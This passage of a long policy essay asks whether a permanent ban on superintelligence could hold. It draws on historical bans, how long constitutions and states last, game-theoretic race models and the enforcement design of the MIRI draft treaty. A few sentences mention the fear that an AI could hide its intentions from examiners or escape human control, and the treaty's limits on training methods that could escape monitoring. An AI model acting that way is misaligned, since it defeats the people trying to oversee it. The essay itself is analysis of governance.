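The treaty that the three governments signed in 1963 has done much better. It forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and has been in force for 63 years. But its members gave up little, since they could carry on testing underground, and the United States did so until 1992. France and China stayed out, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic, which many analysts attribute to a secret test by Israel, a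 party to the treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how badly a ban can fail without anyone being able to prove it. It forbids governments to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, but the Soviet government signed the convention and then expanded its own programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, seventeen years after the convention came into force.

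The bans on human cloning are the clearest success. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many governments made it illegal to clone a person, and nobody has credibly claimed to have done it since. Researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, so technical difficulty alone doesn't explain why the bans have held. However, the bans deny people little, because very few want a clone of themselves.

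Editing the genes of embryos that will become children could be worth much more to parents, and the ban on it has already failed once. More than seventy countries forbid it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a third child followed. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No other team had announced such a birth by 2025, but that year several American start-ups were working towards heritable editing, while professional societies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

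Several of these bans succeeded for their own purposes, but a ban on superintelligence has to meet a stricter standard, because it fails if anyone builds even one system. By that standard, the Japanese restrictions and the convention on biological weapons failed from the start. The test moratorium failed after 34 months, and the ban on editing embryos failed when one scientist with a small team ignored it. Only the bans on human cloning and the seven-month recombinant DNA pause would pass.

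Observant Jews have refused to eat pork for well over two thousand years, longer than any state has enforced a ban on a technology. That rule has lasted even though many people have broken it, but a ban on superintelligence would fail the first time anyone broke it.

Defenders of a long pause see this history more hopefully. They point out that governments achieved all these restraints without a world police state, and that countries that ignore international rules rarely attract the best researchers. India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons, but decades after the Americans and with designs no better than those of the 1940s and 1950s. This suggests that a forbidden technology would advance slowly, but over a thousand years even a slow project has plenty of time to finish. Most of the successful halts are also only about fifty years old, so they are useful evidence about a ban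 meant to last a century but very weak evidence about one meant to last a thousand years.

### The lifespans of constitutions and states

A handful of bans is a small sample, but there is much more data on how long other institutions last. Constitutions are a reasonable comparison because they too are rules that people write to bind those who come later. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 onwards. Half of all constitutions end within 18 years, and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, gives a median lifespan of 19 years.

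If constitutions have a median lifespan of nineteen years and a constant risk of ending, that risk is $\ln 2/19$, about 3.6% a year. A ban with the same risk would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting 1,400 years, one lifetime in a long-lived civilisation. For even odds of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be more than seventy times smaller.

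The risk actually changes with age. *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), an I-CONnect blog post by one of the three scholars, compares it with the risk of divorce, which rises for the first few years of a marriage and then declines. For constitutions, the risk peaks at about age fifteen and is roughly a quarter lower at fifty. The post gives lower yearly risks than a nineteen-year median implies, so only the shape of the curve is useful here. It suggests that rules become somewhat more secure with age, but that the risk falls much more slowly than $1/t^2$.

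Elkins and colleagues also found that a coup more than doubles the risk that a constitution will end, and that defeat in war raises it by about half, which fits the earlier arithmetic about bad decades. They argue that the main threat comes from ambitious leaders who find the rules in their way. In 1937, for example, President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil scrapped a three-year-old constitution that would have stopped him from being re-elected. Clear written rules offer some protection, because citizens can see what counts as a violation and are more confident that others will resist it too. A numerical limit on training runs could work the same way, for as long as the number still marks the point where the danger begins.

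A constitution that is easy to amend is estimated to have a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that is hard to amend. If the risk of ending were constant, it would be 0.7% a year for the first and 4.1% for the second. The technical details of a ban should probably be easy to amend too. But while a constitution can survive many amendments, a single amendment allowing one launch of superintelligence would end the ban, even if the rest of the treaty stayed the same. The amendment procedure in MIRI's draft treaty would therefore help the treaty last, but it might not help preserve the ban.

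States last longer than their constitutions. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) mentions an average polity lifespan of 201 years, taken from research on historical crises. If a polity's risk of ending were constant, it would be about 0.5% a year, and a ban with the same risk would have roughly a one in a thousand chance of lasting 1,400 years.

Age does not seem to make states safer either. In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) analysed hundreds of premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, the reverse of the Lindy effect. They suggest possible causes including growing inequality and environmental damage. In Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023), Tim Kohler, an archaeologist who worked on the analysis, says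 droughts and other outside shocks are often "just triggers" whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. If the same pattern held today, which nobody has shown, China's present state would have more than a century of rising risk ahead, while the United States would already have reached the plateau.

These figures need some caution because historians disagree about many of the dates, and the "end" of a state can mean anything from a general collapse to a coup that replaced one dynasty with another. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes how Kemp compiled the main list of states behind the figures. An earlier analysis of 42 empires, which Kemp also discusses, found that an empire's risk of ending was the same at every age.

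A ban might also outlive the government that agreed to it. Russia took over the Soviet Union's treaty obligations in 1991, and the Biological Weapons Convention stayed in force. But that succession was unusually orderly, and a ban on superintelligence would be vulnerable during a disorderly one, when there might be nobody monitoring the computers.

### How a pause becomes permanent

Some halts last far longer than announced. During Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011, the government took the oldest reactors offline, and most of them never produced power again. The last closures were due by the end of 2022, and even the gas shortage after Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed them by only a few months, to April 2023. By then the operators had spent years planning to shut down. Once everybody has had time to adjust to a halt, lifting it is more disruptive than keeping it.

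A government can stop a technology without banning it, by setting a safety standard that nobody can meet. Building a nuclear power station has always been legal in the United States, but for more than thirty years from the late 1970s no company began building a new one. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that nuclear power would supply more than half of American electricity by 2000, but the actual share was about a fifth. High interest rates and weak demand were partly to blame, but regulators also kept tightening safety rules, which did much to make new plants unaffordable.

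Superintelligence seems especially prone to this. One of the main fears is that an AI could hide its intentions even from people examining it closely, and it is unclear what evidence would prove that a particular system was not doing so. Some critics of a pause doubt that developers could supply such proof within decades, or possibly centuries, if a law required it before a ban could be lifted. The Future of Life Institute's condition of scientific consensus is less strict, but a sizeable minority of sceptical scientists could still keep the ban in place.

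Fear of what would happen when the ban ended could also keep it going. If computers and methods keep improving while large training runs are illegal, lifting the ban would let developers use all the accumulated progress at once. With the price of computation halving every two and a half years, a given budget would buy 256 times as much after twenty years. Bostrom lists such a sudden advance among the dangers of pausing. A cautious government would foresee it and hesitate to lift the ban, and the longer it waited, the bigger the jump would become. A ban that also froze chipmaking and AI research would avoid much of this problem, so it might be easier to lift.

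People may also keep putting the decision off. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but balks at the edge. A steady discount rate cannot sensibly explain such behaviour, because it would have to be about 50% a minute. People seem instead to give special weight to whatever is about to happen. Suppose a launch would bring immediate harm of 10, in fear and upheaval, and later benefits of 15, and that people count anything in the future at half its value. Launching today looks like a mistake, because the harm of 10 exceeds the discounted benefit of 7.5. Launching next year looks sensible, because the harm is then discounted too, to 5. So they schedule the launch for next year, but when the date arrives they make the same calculation and postpone it again.

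Bostrom points out that a launch can keep being postponed even if every individual is consistent. The people who control the launch may always come from a group that has good personal reasons to wait a few decades, such as those who are neither very old nor very ill. By the time those decades have passed, new people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. In a civilisation with radical life extension, almost everyone would belong to that group all the time.

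He thinks competition would probably end such endless delay, because a rival would eventually go ahead. He is more worried about a single dominant actor, or an international body free to choose the date. This creates a trade-off for anyone designing a ban. A ban can last only if it keeps rivals from building, but keeping them from building also removes the main safeguard against the ban outliving its purpose.

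This inertia makes repeal less likely but has no effect on secret projects. Even if it eliminated the risk of repeal, and secret builders still had a 0.1% chance of succeeding each year, the ban would again have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

### Why history is a weak guide

No historical record could show that a ban was safe enough to last ten thousand years. Laplace's rule, which Ord connects with the Lindy effect, puts the chance of a failure in the next year at $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ years without one. For the 1963 test ban treaty, 63 years give an estimate of about 1.5% a year, even if one ignores the suspected Israeli test. Lowering the estimate to 0.1% would take almost a thousand years without a failure, and being 95% confident that the annual risk was below 1 in 14,400 would take about 43,000 years. A civilisation could reasonably believe that its ban was that safe only if it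 understood why the ban worked.

The bans that people have kept are also weak evidence about what happens when a technology is very valuable. Governments gave up atmospheric nuclear tests when they could test underground, and the United States gave up biological weapons when it already had nuclear ones. Few of the bans covered anything as valuable as superintelligence might be, and superintelligence would have no comparable substitute. American nuclear power comes closest to a counterexample, since the country largely stopped building reactors that officials had expected to produce most of its electricity. The example is relevant because governments act on what they believe a technology is worth, and promises about one that nobody has built are easy to doubt. But other sources of electricity were available, and no country could expect to dominate the world by building more reactors.

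The people who kept and broke these bans also had ordinary lifespans, and it is unclear how much that matters. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should expire after nineteen years, because by then most of the adults alive at its start would be dead. Coincidentally, Elkins and colleagues found that the median lifespan of a constitution is also nineteen years. If constitutions failed mainly because new generations replaced the people who wrote them, then for people who live 1,400 years, Jefferson's rule would let a ban run for nearly a thousand years. But coups and lost wars explain many of the failures, and longer lives would not obviously make either less common.

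## Whether rival powers would keep the agreement

The usual objection to a ban on superintelligence is that every government gains by building it, whatever the others do. Building it puts a state ahead of rivals that keep the ban and stops it falling behind any that break it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay that rejects this argument, summarises it as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Its commentator pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and over $53 billion of investment, and warned that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

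If both sides would still prefer that everyone kept the ban, game theorists call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. The standard solution works when the same rivals face each other year after year.

### How repetition supports an agreement

Suppose two states decide every year whether to keep an agreement. Let $R$ be a state's payoff in a year when both keep it, $T$ its payoff when it alone breaks it, and $P$ its payoff when both break it. $T$ is larger than $R$, which is larger than $P$, and a state that keeps the agreement while its rival breaks it gets less than $P$. Let $\delta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

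Each state threatens to stop cooperating for good after a single breach. Keeping the agreement is then worth $R$ every year, while breaking it is worth $T$ once and $P$ every year after that. Keeping it pays if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ T+\frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

If a state gets $T=5$ for cheating while its rival complies, $R=3$ when both comply and $P=1$ when both cheat, the discount factor $\delta$ has to be at least 0.5 for the agreement to hold. Cheating would be worthwhile only for a state that cared less than half as much about next year as about this one.

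People who discount the future at 3% have a $\delta$ of about 0.95 if they have 40 years left to live, and about 0.97 if they have 1,400. Ordinary lives are already long enough to sustain the agreement, and longer ones help mainly when cheating is hard to notice. If a breach stays hidden for $n$ years, the condition applies to $\delta^n$ instead of $\delta$. In this example, the shorter-lived people could keep the agreement even if breaches stayed hidden for 12 years, and the longer-lived people could keep it even if they stayed hidden for 22.

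Fear of punishment would not keep rival powers to an agreement with a known end date. Neither side could be punished later for cheating in the final year, so both would cheat then. Knowing this, neither would have a reason to comply the year before, and so on back to the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out this textbook result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. An indefinite ban therefore has one advantage over a pause that ends on a fixed day, because it has no known final year.

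### A breach that nobody can punish

The threat of punishment can deter a state from breaking the agreement only if the other states could still carry it out afterwards. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it might be too powerful for anyone to punish, and if it lost control, there might be nobody left to punish it.

A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose a state that breaks the ban has a chance $s$ of a lasting win, worth $W$ a year for ever. It has a chance $d$ of causing a catastrophe, which is worth 0. Otherwise the attempt fails, the rivals retaliate, and everyone gets $P$ a year from then on. Keeping the ban pays if

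$$\frac{R}{1-\delta}\ >\ \frac{sW+(1-s-d)P}{1-\delta}\qquad\text{or}\qquad R\ >\ sW+(1-s-d)P$$

How far ahead a state's citizens plan no longer affects its choice. Suppose $R=3$, $W=10$, $P=1$ and the chance of catastrophe is 15%. For a state with a 20% chance of winning, keeping the ban is worth 3 and breaking it is worth 2.65, so it keeps the ban. If its chance of winning is 30%, breaking the ban is worth 3.55, so it breaks it. The tipping point is a chance of about 24%.

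Living longer does not by itself change the comparison, since it multiplies every term by the same factor. Long life helps if it makes the prize smaller. People who already have the medicine that superintelligence might have brought them have less to gain from winning, and if that cuts $W$ from 10 to 5, the ban holds up to a 54% chance of winning. Long life also helps if it means that catastrophe would destroy more. Suppose that being alive is worth an extra 5 a year under every outcome except catastrophe, so that $R$, $W$ and $P$ become 8, 15 and 6. For the state with a 30% chance of winning, keeping the ban is now worth 8 and breaking it 7.8, so the ban narrowly holds.

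Abraham and colleagues noticed the same difficulty, that AGI would be a one-time event that ends the game. In their model, two countries invest year after year, with a fixed chance each year that AGI fails to arrive. If that chance is close to 1, cooperation can survive, because the steady returns from careful development outweigh a prize that will probably not come soon. The result is less reassuring for a ban, because the model assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive whatever the countries do, whereas under a ban a secret project is the main thing that would make superintelligence likely.

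### When the danger is shared

Catastrophe has so far been a fairly small part of the calculation. The models that put it at the centre build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the original model. In that model, several teams each have some level of capability and choose how much to give up for safety, and the team with the most left wins. A team that skimps on safety is more likely to win, which pushes the others to skimp too. A disaster gives every team a payoff of zero, so in the model it is never worse than losing everything to a rival.

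Later models drop that ceiling, and the prisoner's dilemma can then become a milder problem. In the one-shot version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, each of two countries develops AGI either carefully or in a hurry. Suppose a careful country has a 25% chance of beating a hurried one, instead of 50% against another careful one, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. Hurrying then gains a country 2 on average. If the added danger from hurried development leaves everybody 1 worse off, both countries hurry and both regret it. If it leaves everybody 3 worse off, neither gains by hurrying as long as the other is careful. But once one country hurries, the other may as well do the same. It is therefore stable for both to be careful and also for both to hurry, and the countries need some way to settle on being careful.

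Whether rivals hold back also depends on whether a second project adds to the danger. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyses a small game about self-improving AI. If each project adds its own risk, a middling level of risk produces a prisoner's dilemma, and a high level makes each side hold back even if the other goes ahead. If the second project adds no risk, the same high level gives each side a reason to hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

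### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. They are mostly philosophers, and two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. They conclude that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest if the state thinks losing control would be bad enough.

Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state can win safely, lose to a rival that keeps control of its superintelligence, or suffer a catastrophe along with everyone else. Its best choice depends on four variables. The capability gap is how far one state is ahead of the other. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence is measured relative to the value of a safe win, and may exceed it. Technological uncertainty is doubt about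 whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, and the greater it is, the less a lead guarantees victory.

The assumed chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. The 15% is an educated guess based on two surveys, neither of which asked about a race between two superpowers. In the more recent one, of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. Assuming zero risk after a pause is optimistic.

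The model has four possible "worlds", depending on which outcomes are stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause, because catastrophe would cost too much.
- In Preemption, both race, because they fear the rival's victory more than they fear catastrophe. The classic prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable. Each state prefers to pause if the other will.
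- In Subversion, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

To see where the boundaries lie, write $C$ for the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, $a$ for the winner's advantage, $k$ for the 15% risk and $\sigma$ for uncertainty. Let $L$ be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, which is 50% for equals. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

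$$C\ \ge\ \frac{a}{k}\left(1-e^{-k/\sigma}\right)L-1$$

and it does best to pause even against a racing rival if

$$C\ \ge\ \frac{a(1-k)}{k}\left(e^{k/\sigma}-1\right)L-1$$

The table applies these formulas to five situations. The figures are not in the paper. Except in the third row, $\sigma$ is 0.1.

| Situation | Both race if $C$ is below | Both pause if $C$ is above | World in between |
|---|---|---|---|
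| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 | Trust |
| Equal states, loser keeps 30% | 0.8 | 5.9 | Trust |
| Equal states, uncertainty doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 | Trust |
| Leader wins 73% of equal contests | 2.8 | 4.3 | Trust |
| Leader wins 88% of equal contests | 1.4 | 3.6 | Subversion |

A smaller prize and more uncertainty both make a pause easier. Between equals, Trust applies across a very wide range of costs, which suggests that much would depend on diplomacy.

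These costs are easier to judge by comparing defeat with extinction. If life after losing to a rival would be half as good as life after winning, extinction would add a loss equal to that of defeat. Its cost is then 1, and equally matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest race. If life after losing would be 70% as good, the cost is 2.3 and they are in Trust. At 90%, the cost is 9 and both pause. Someone who expected to keep their health and live another thousand years under a foreign hegemon would lose much less by defeat than by extinction, which is probably the best argument that long-lived people would restrain themselves. But it assumes a fairly mild hegemon, and people who expected centuries of tyranny would be more inclined to race.

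Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see AI as a risk. They cite the open letters of 2023, a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans said AI poses risks to humanity, and the new government institutes for AI safety. They concede that there still seems to be limited room for a moratorium. Concern about AI can also fall again. One of their examples is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

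The model by Roussel and colleagues has only two countries, which play the game once. They expect that adding countries would make a moratorium harder, and that in a repeated game pausing might make sense only until extra safety was worth less than building superintelligence first. They also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president facing an election may care more about the next two years than the country does. In the model, the race ends when one country builds superintelligence, but a real loser might continue and build its own.

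### Why a lasting ban is harder to keep than a pause

A bigger problem is that pausing in this model is different from obeying an indefinite ban. A state that obeys the ban never builds superintelligence. A state that pauses in the model is still trying to build it, just slowly and safely, and when both states pause, one of them eventually wins.

The model can be adjusted for this by assuming that a state that cheats has no competitor and is sure to finish first. Consider two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest that value the present balance of power halfway between victory and defeat, the same value they place on a mutual pause in the original model. The harm from a catastrophe needed to deter both from cheating rises moderately, from 1.6 to 2.3.

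Under a ban, a state that believes its rival is already cheating always does better by joining the race. In the original model, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so it will pause if the catastrophe would be bad enough. A state that keeps obeying a ban has no chance of winning, and it faces the same 15% risk of catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect its choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak result for the race to AGI, in which rivals deploy early however large the catastrophe might be.

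A state has reason to keep the agreement while its rival cheats only if a second project would add danger of its own. If each project brings an independent 15% risk, the total for two is about 28%, and a state should stay out of the race when $C$ is above 2.8, even if its rival is cheating. Two projects using different methods might well fail independently, but if the first superintelligence determined the outcome, good or bad, the second would hardly matter.

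A lasting ban depends mostly on trust, because each side has to believe that the others are keeping it, and a false suspicion can end it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the whole contest over superintelligence a "trust dilemma". They argue that the belief that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, which usually motivates a race, also makes the race likely to cause a great-power war or a loss of control. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a government that races "just in case" may bring about the race it feared.

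### What each side can see

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), models two firms that push a technology forward until they choose to stop for good. Each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, they stop at a definite point. If the news travels slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, because if one firm stopped first, its rival wouldn't know and would pull ahead.

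In the model, each firm may also suspect that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race until disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms almost never race for ever. Better information can do harm when trust is moderate, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait instead of stopping first.

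Fudenberg and Koh's later model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), is closer to a standing agreement because firms can slow down and speed up again. There is no risk of disaster while AI stays within a steadily rising safety limit, and some risk whenever it exceeds that limit. Suppose a firm that develops at full speed gains 4% a year in profit, its rival's full-speed progress costs it 2%, and the safety limit rises at half of full speed. If exceeding the limit carries a constant risk below 1% a year, the firms cannot keep to it indefinitely. If the risk is above 2%, keeping to the limit is stable and a permanent race is not. Between 1% and 2%, both are possible. The discount rate does not affect either cutoff, so patience again does not help. Patience does help if the risk keeps growing as the race goes on, because patient firms care more about the later years, when the risk is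 highest.

More patient firms can also keep their agreement when new capabilities stay hidden for longer. With a constant 1.5% risk in this example, the model's formula gives a limit of 31 years at a 3% discount rate and 16 years at 5%. A long-lived civilisation might therefore accept slower inspections, but only because a lead in this model is never final. If a firm that cheated could finish a superintelligence in secret and win for good, the others would have to find the project before then.

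In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams that know more about one another take greater risks, which seems to count against inspections. But those teams choose only once, so they cannot act on what they later learn. Under a ban, a state could respond if it learned that a rival was cheating. Knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence still tempts it to cut corners, so an inspection system would ideally detect cheating while revealing as little as possible about each state's progress.

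### Sabotage instead of trust

States that don't trust each other could threaten to wreck any AI project that looks dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think states already have the means and motive to attack a rival's bid for superintelligence, because AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattack and other sabotage. They are describing a standoff that may soon exist, not calling for attacks, and they suggest ways to make it more stable.

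The threat of sabotage can change a calculating government's mind even if the sabotage would usually fail. The state in the earlier example, which broke the ban with a 30% chance of a lasting win, would do better to keep the ban if its rivals had a bit more than a one in five chance of wrecking the project in time.

Over centuries, though, some governments will miscalculate and try to build superintelligence anyway, and stopping them requires much more reliable sabotage than deterring sensible governments does. Suppose one government tries each century, and an attempt left alone has a 45% chance of ending in either victory or catastrophe. If sabotage stops one attempt in five, the ban has a 0.2% chance of lasting 1,400 years. If it stops 99 in a hundred, the chance is 94%.

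Sabotage would also have to keep working as the targets changed. Today's largest AI projects need enormous data centres that rivals can find and attack, but a state could protect its project by hardening it, hiding it or spreading it out. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller recommends considering such measures to prevent attacks on AGI projects. They would make war less likely in one way, but they would also make sabotage less effective at enforcing a ban. Mueller also notes that the victim of a covert attack may not know whom to retaliate against, and that leaders act on what they believe about a technology. A government that wrongly thought a rival was close to superintelligence might start a war over an ordinary data centre.

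Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, sees the main danger in a long period before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and prone to miscalculate. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees and thinks that speed itself makes companies and governments careless. A ban would prolong the period that worries Kreps for centuries, so her argument is a serious objection to relying on sabotage alone. It is weaker against a ban with good inspections, which would remove much of the uncertainty.

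James Fearon, also in that volume, argues that AGI would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or defend itself perfectly against one, so even a state with a huge lead could not safely invade. If that is also true of superintelligence, the lasting win is worth less or is harder to get, and states are less tempted to cheat. But it is harder to justify confidence about what a system much more capable than AGI could not do.

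Nuclear deterrence is also the best evidence on how long such standoffs last, but it covers only the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. Laplace's rule puts the chance of failure at about 1.3% a year, compared with about 1.5% for the test ban treaty. Deterrence might be much safer than that, but the record is too short to show it. MIRI's draft treaty uses sabotage as a last resort against a party already in breach. This at least requires governments to agree in advance on what counts as a dangerous project, whereas under mutual sabotage each government decides alone.

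### Willingness in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, no country had enacted a binding ban on superintelligence, and no treaty forbade it. But politicians had started to propose bans, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked the British and American bills to fears that powerful systems were escaping human control.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), it would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence, restrict the "precursors" that might lead to it, and promote an international ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham,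 to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Private members' bills rarely become law without government backing. The second reading was due on 13 November, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to get much further.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in Congress later that month. Besides the permanent ban, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It proposes up to 20 years in prison for offenders and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It also calls for the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. These international measures are meant to answer the objection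 that under a purely domestic ban, the United States would stop while China continued developing it.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that critics warn slowing down would weaken American competitiveness, and that the Trump administration rejects regulation it considers burdensome. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. He also said "We will only encourage superintelligence", though Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* notes that he seemed to mean AI in general.

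The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), and both versions went to committee. Democrats then won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put these at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, but found it unclear what the new majority would do about AI. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their bill in the new Congress, and overriding a presidential veto would require Republican votes.

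On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His proposal falls well short of a ban.

The companies' position looks more like the Trust world. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and in September he publicly advocated slowing frontier AI development, with support from Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. But support for a slowdown is easy to express while nobody can hold the speakers to it, and none of the four was endorsing a permanent ban. Amodei himself explained in January, in a remark Fudenberg and Koh quote, that a deal for both sides to slow down would be very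 hard to enforce.

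## Finding and stopping builders as the technology gets cheaper

Amodei was talking about a slowdown of a few years. A ban lasting centuries is harder to enforce, because governments would have to find and stop anyone building superintelligence while the work kept getting cheaper. The most detailed plan for this is the MIRI draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It relies on the fact that training a powerful AI takes thousands of scarce, specialised chips. That may stay true for another decade or so, but there is little reason to expect it to last 1,400 years.

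### How the MIRI treaty would work

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through the Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, inspect data centres and update the limits. In an emergency the director-general could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

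The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show the technical body their code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using them, so the treaty would forbid only modifications to them that take more than 10²³ FLOP.

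This only works if governments know where the chips are. The treaty measures computing power in H100s, chips that Nvidia makes for AI data centres. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days to place them in a declared site. They could still own the chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would check that the chips were only running existing models, which would stay legal, or doing other permitted work. They could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun declared computations to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

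The coalition would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

Since better methods can make up for fewer chips, the treaty would restrict research too. The restrictions would cover improvements in training general-purpose AI, training methods that could escape monitoring, and more efficient AI chips, but not applied work such as medical diagnosis. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

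The coalition would normally respond to a state that broke the rules with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before it considered sabotage or force. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The other members could still enforce the ban against any project it started afterwards.

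The United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because such inspections need consensus in the Executive Council. Under the draft, both countries would also run independent checks with their own intelligence services, which partly makes up for this weakness. Blocking an inspection would also look very suspicious, but suspicion alone can be enough to end an agreement of this kind.

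### What inspectors could establish

How much inspectors could learn depends mostly on the size of the site. The table combines two sets of estimates by Scher and colleagues.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily governments could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Below this size, perhaps with great difficulty |
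| 16 | 2 years | With difficulty (the treaty's limit) |
| 1 | 32 years | Not monitored |

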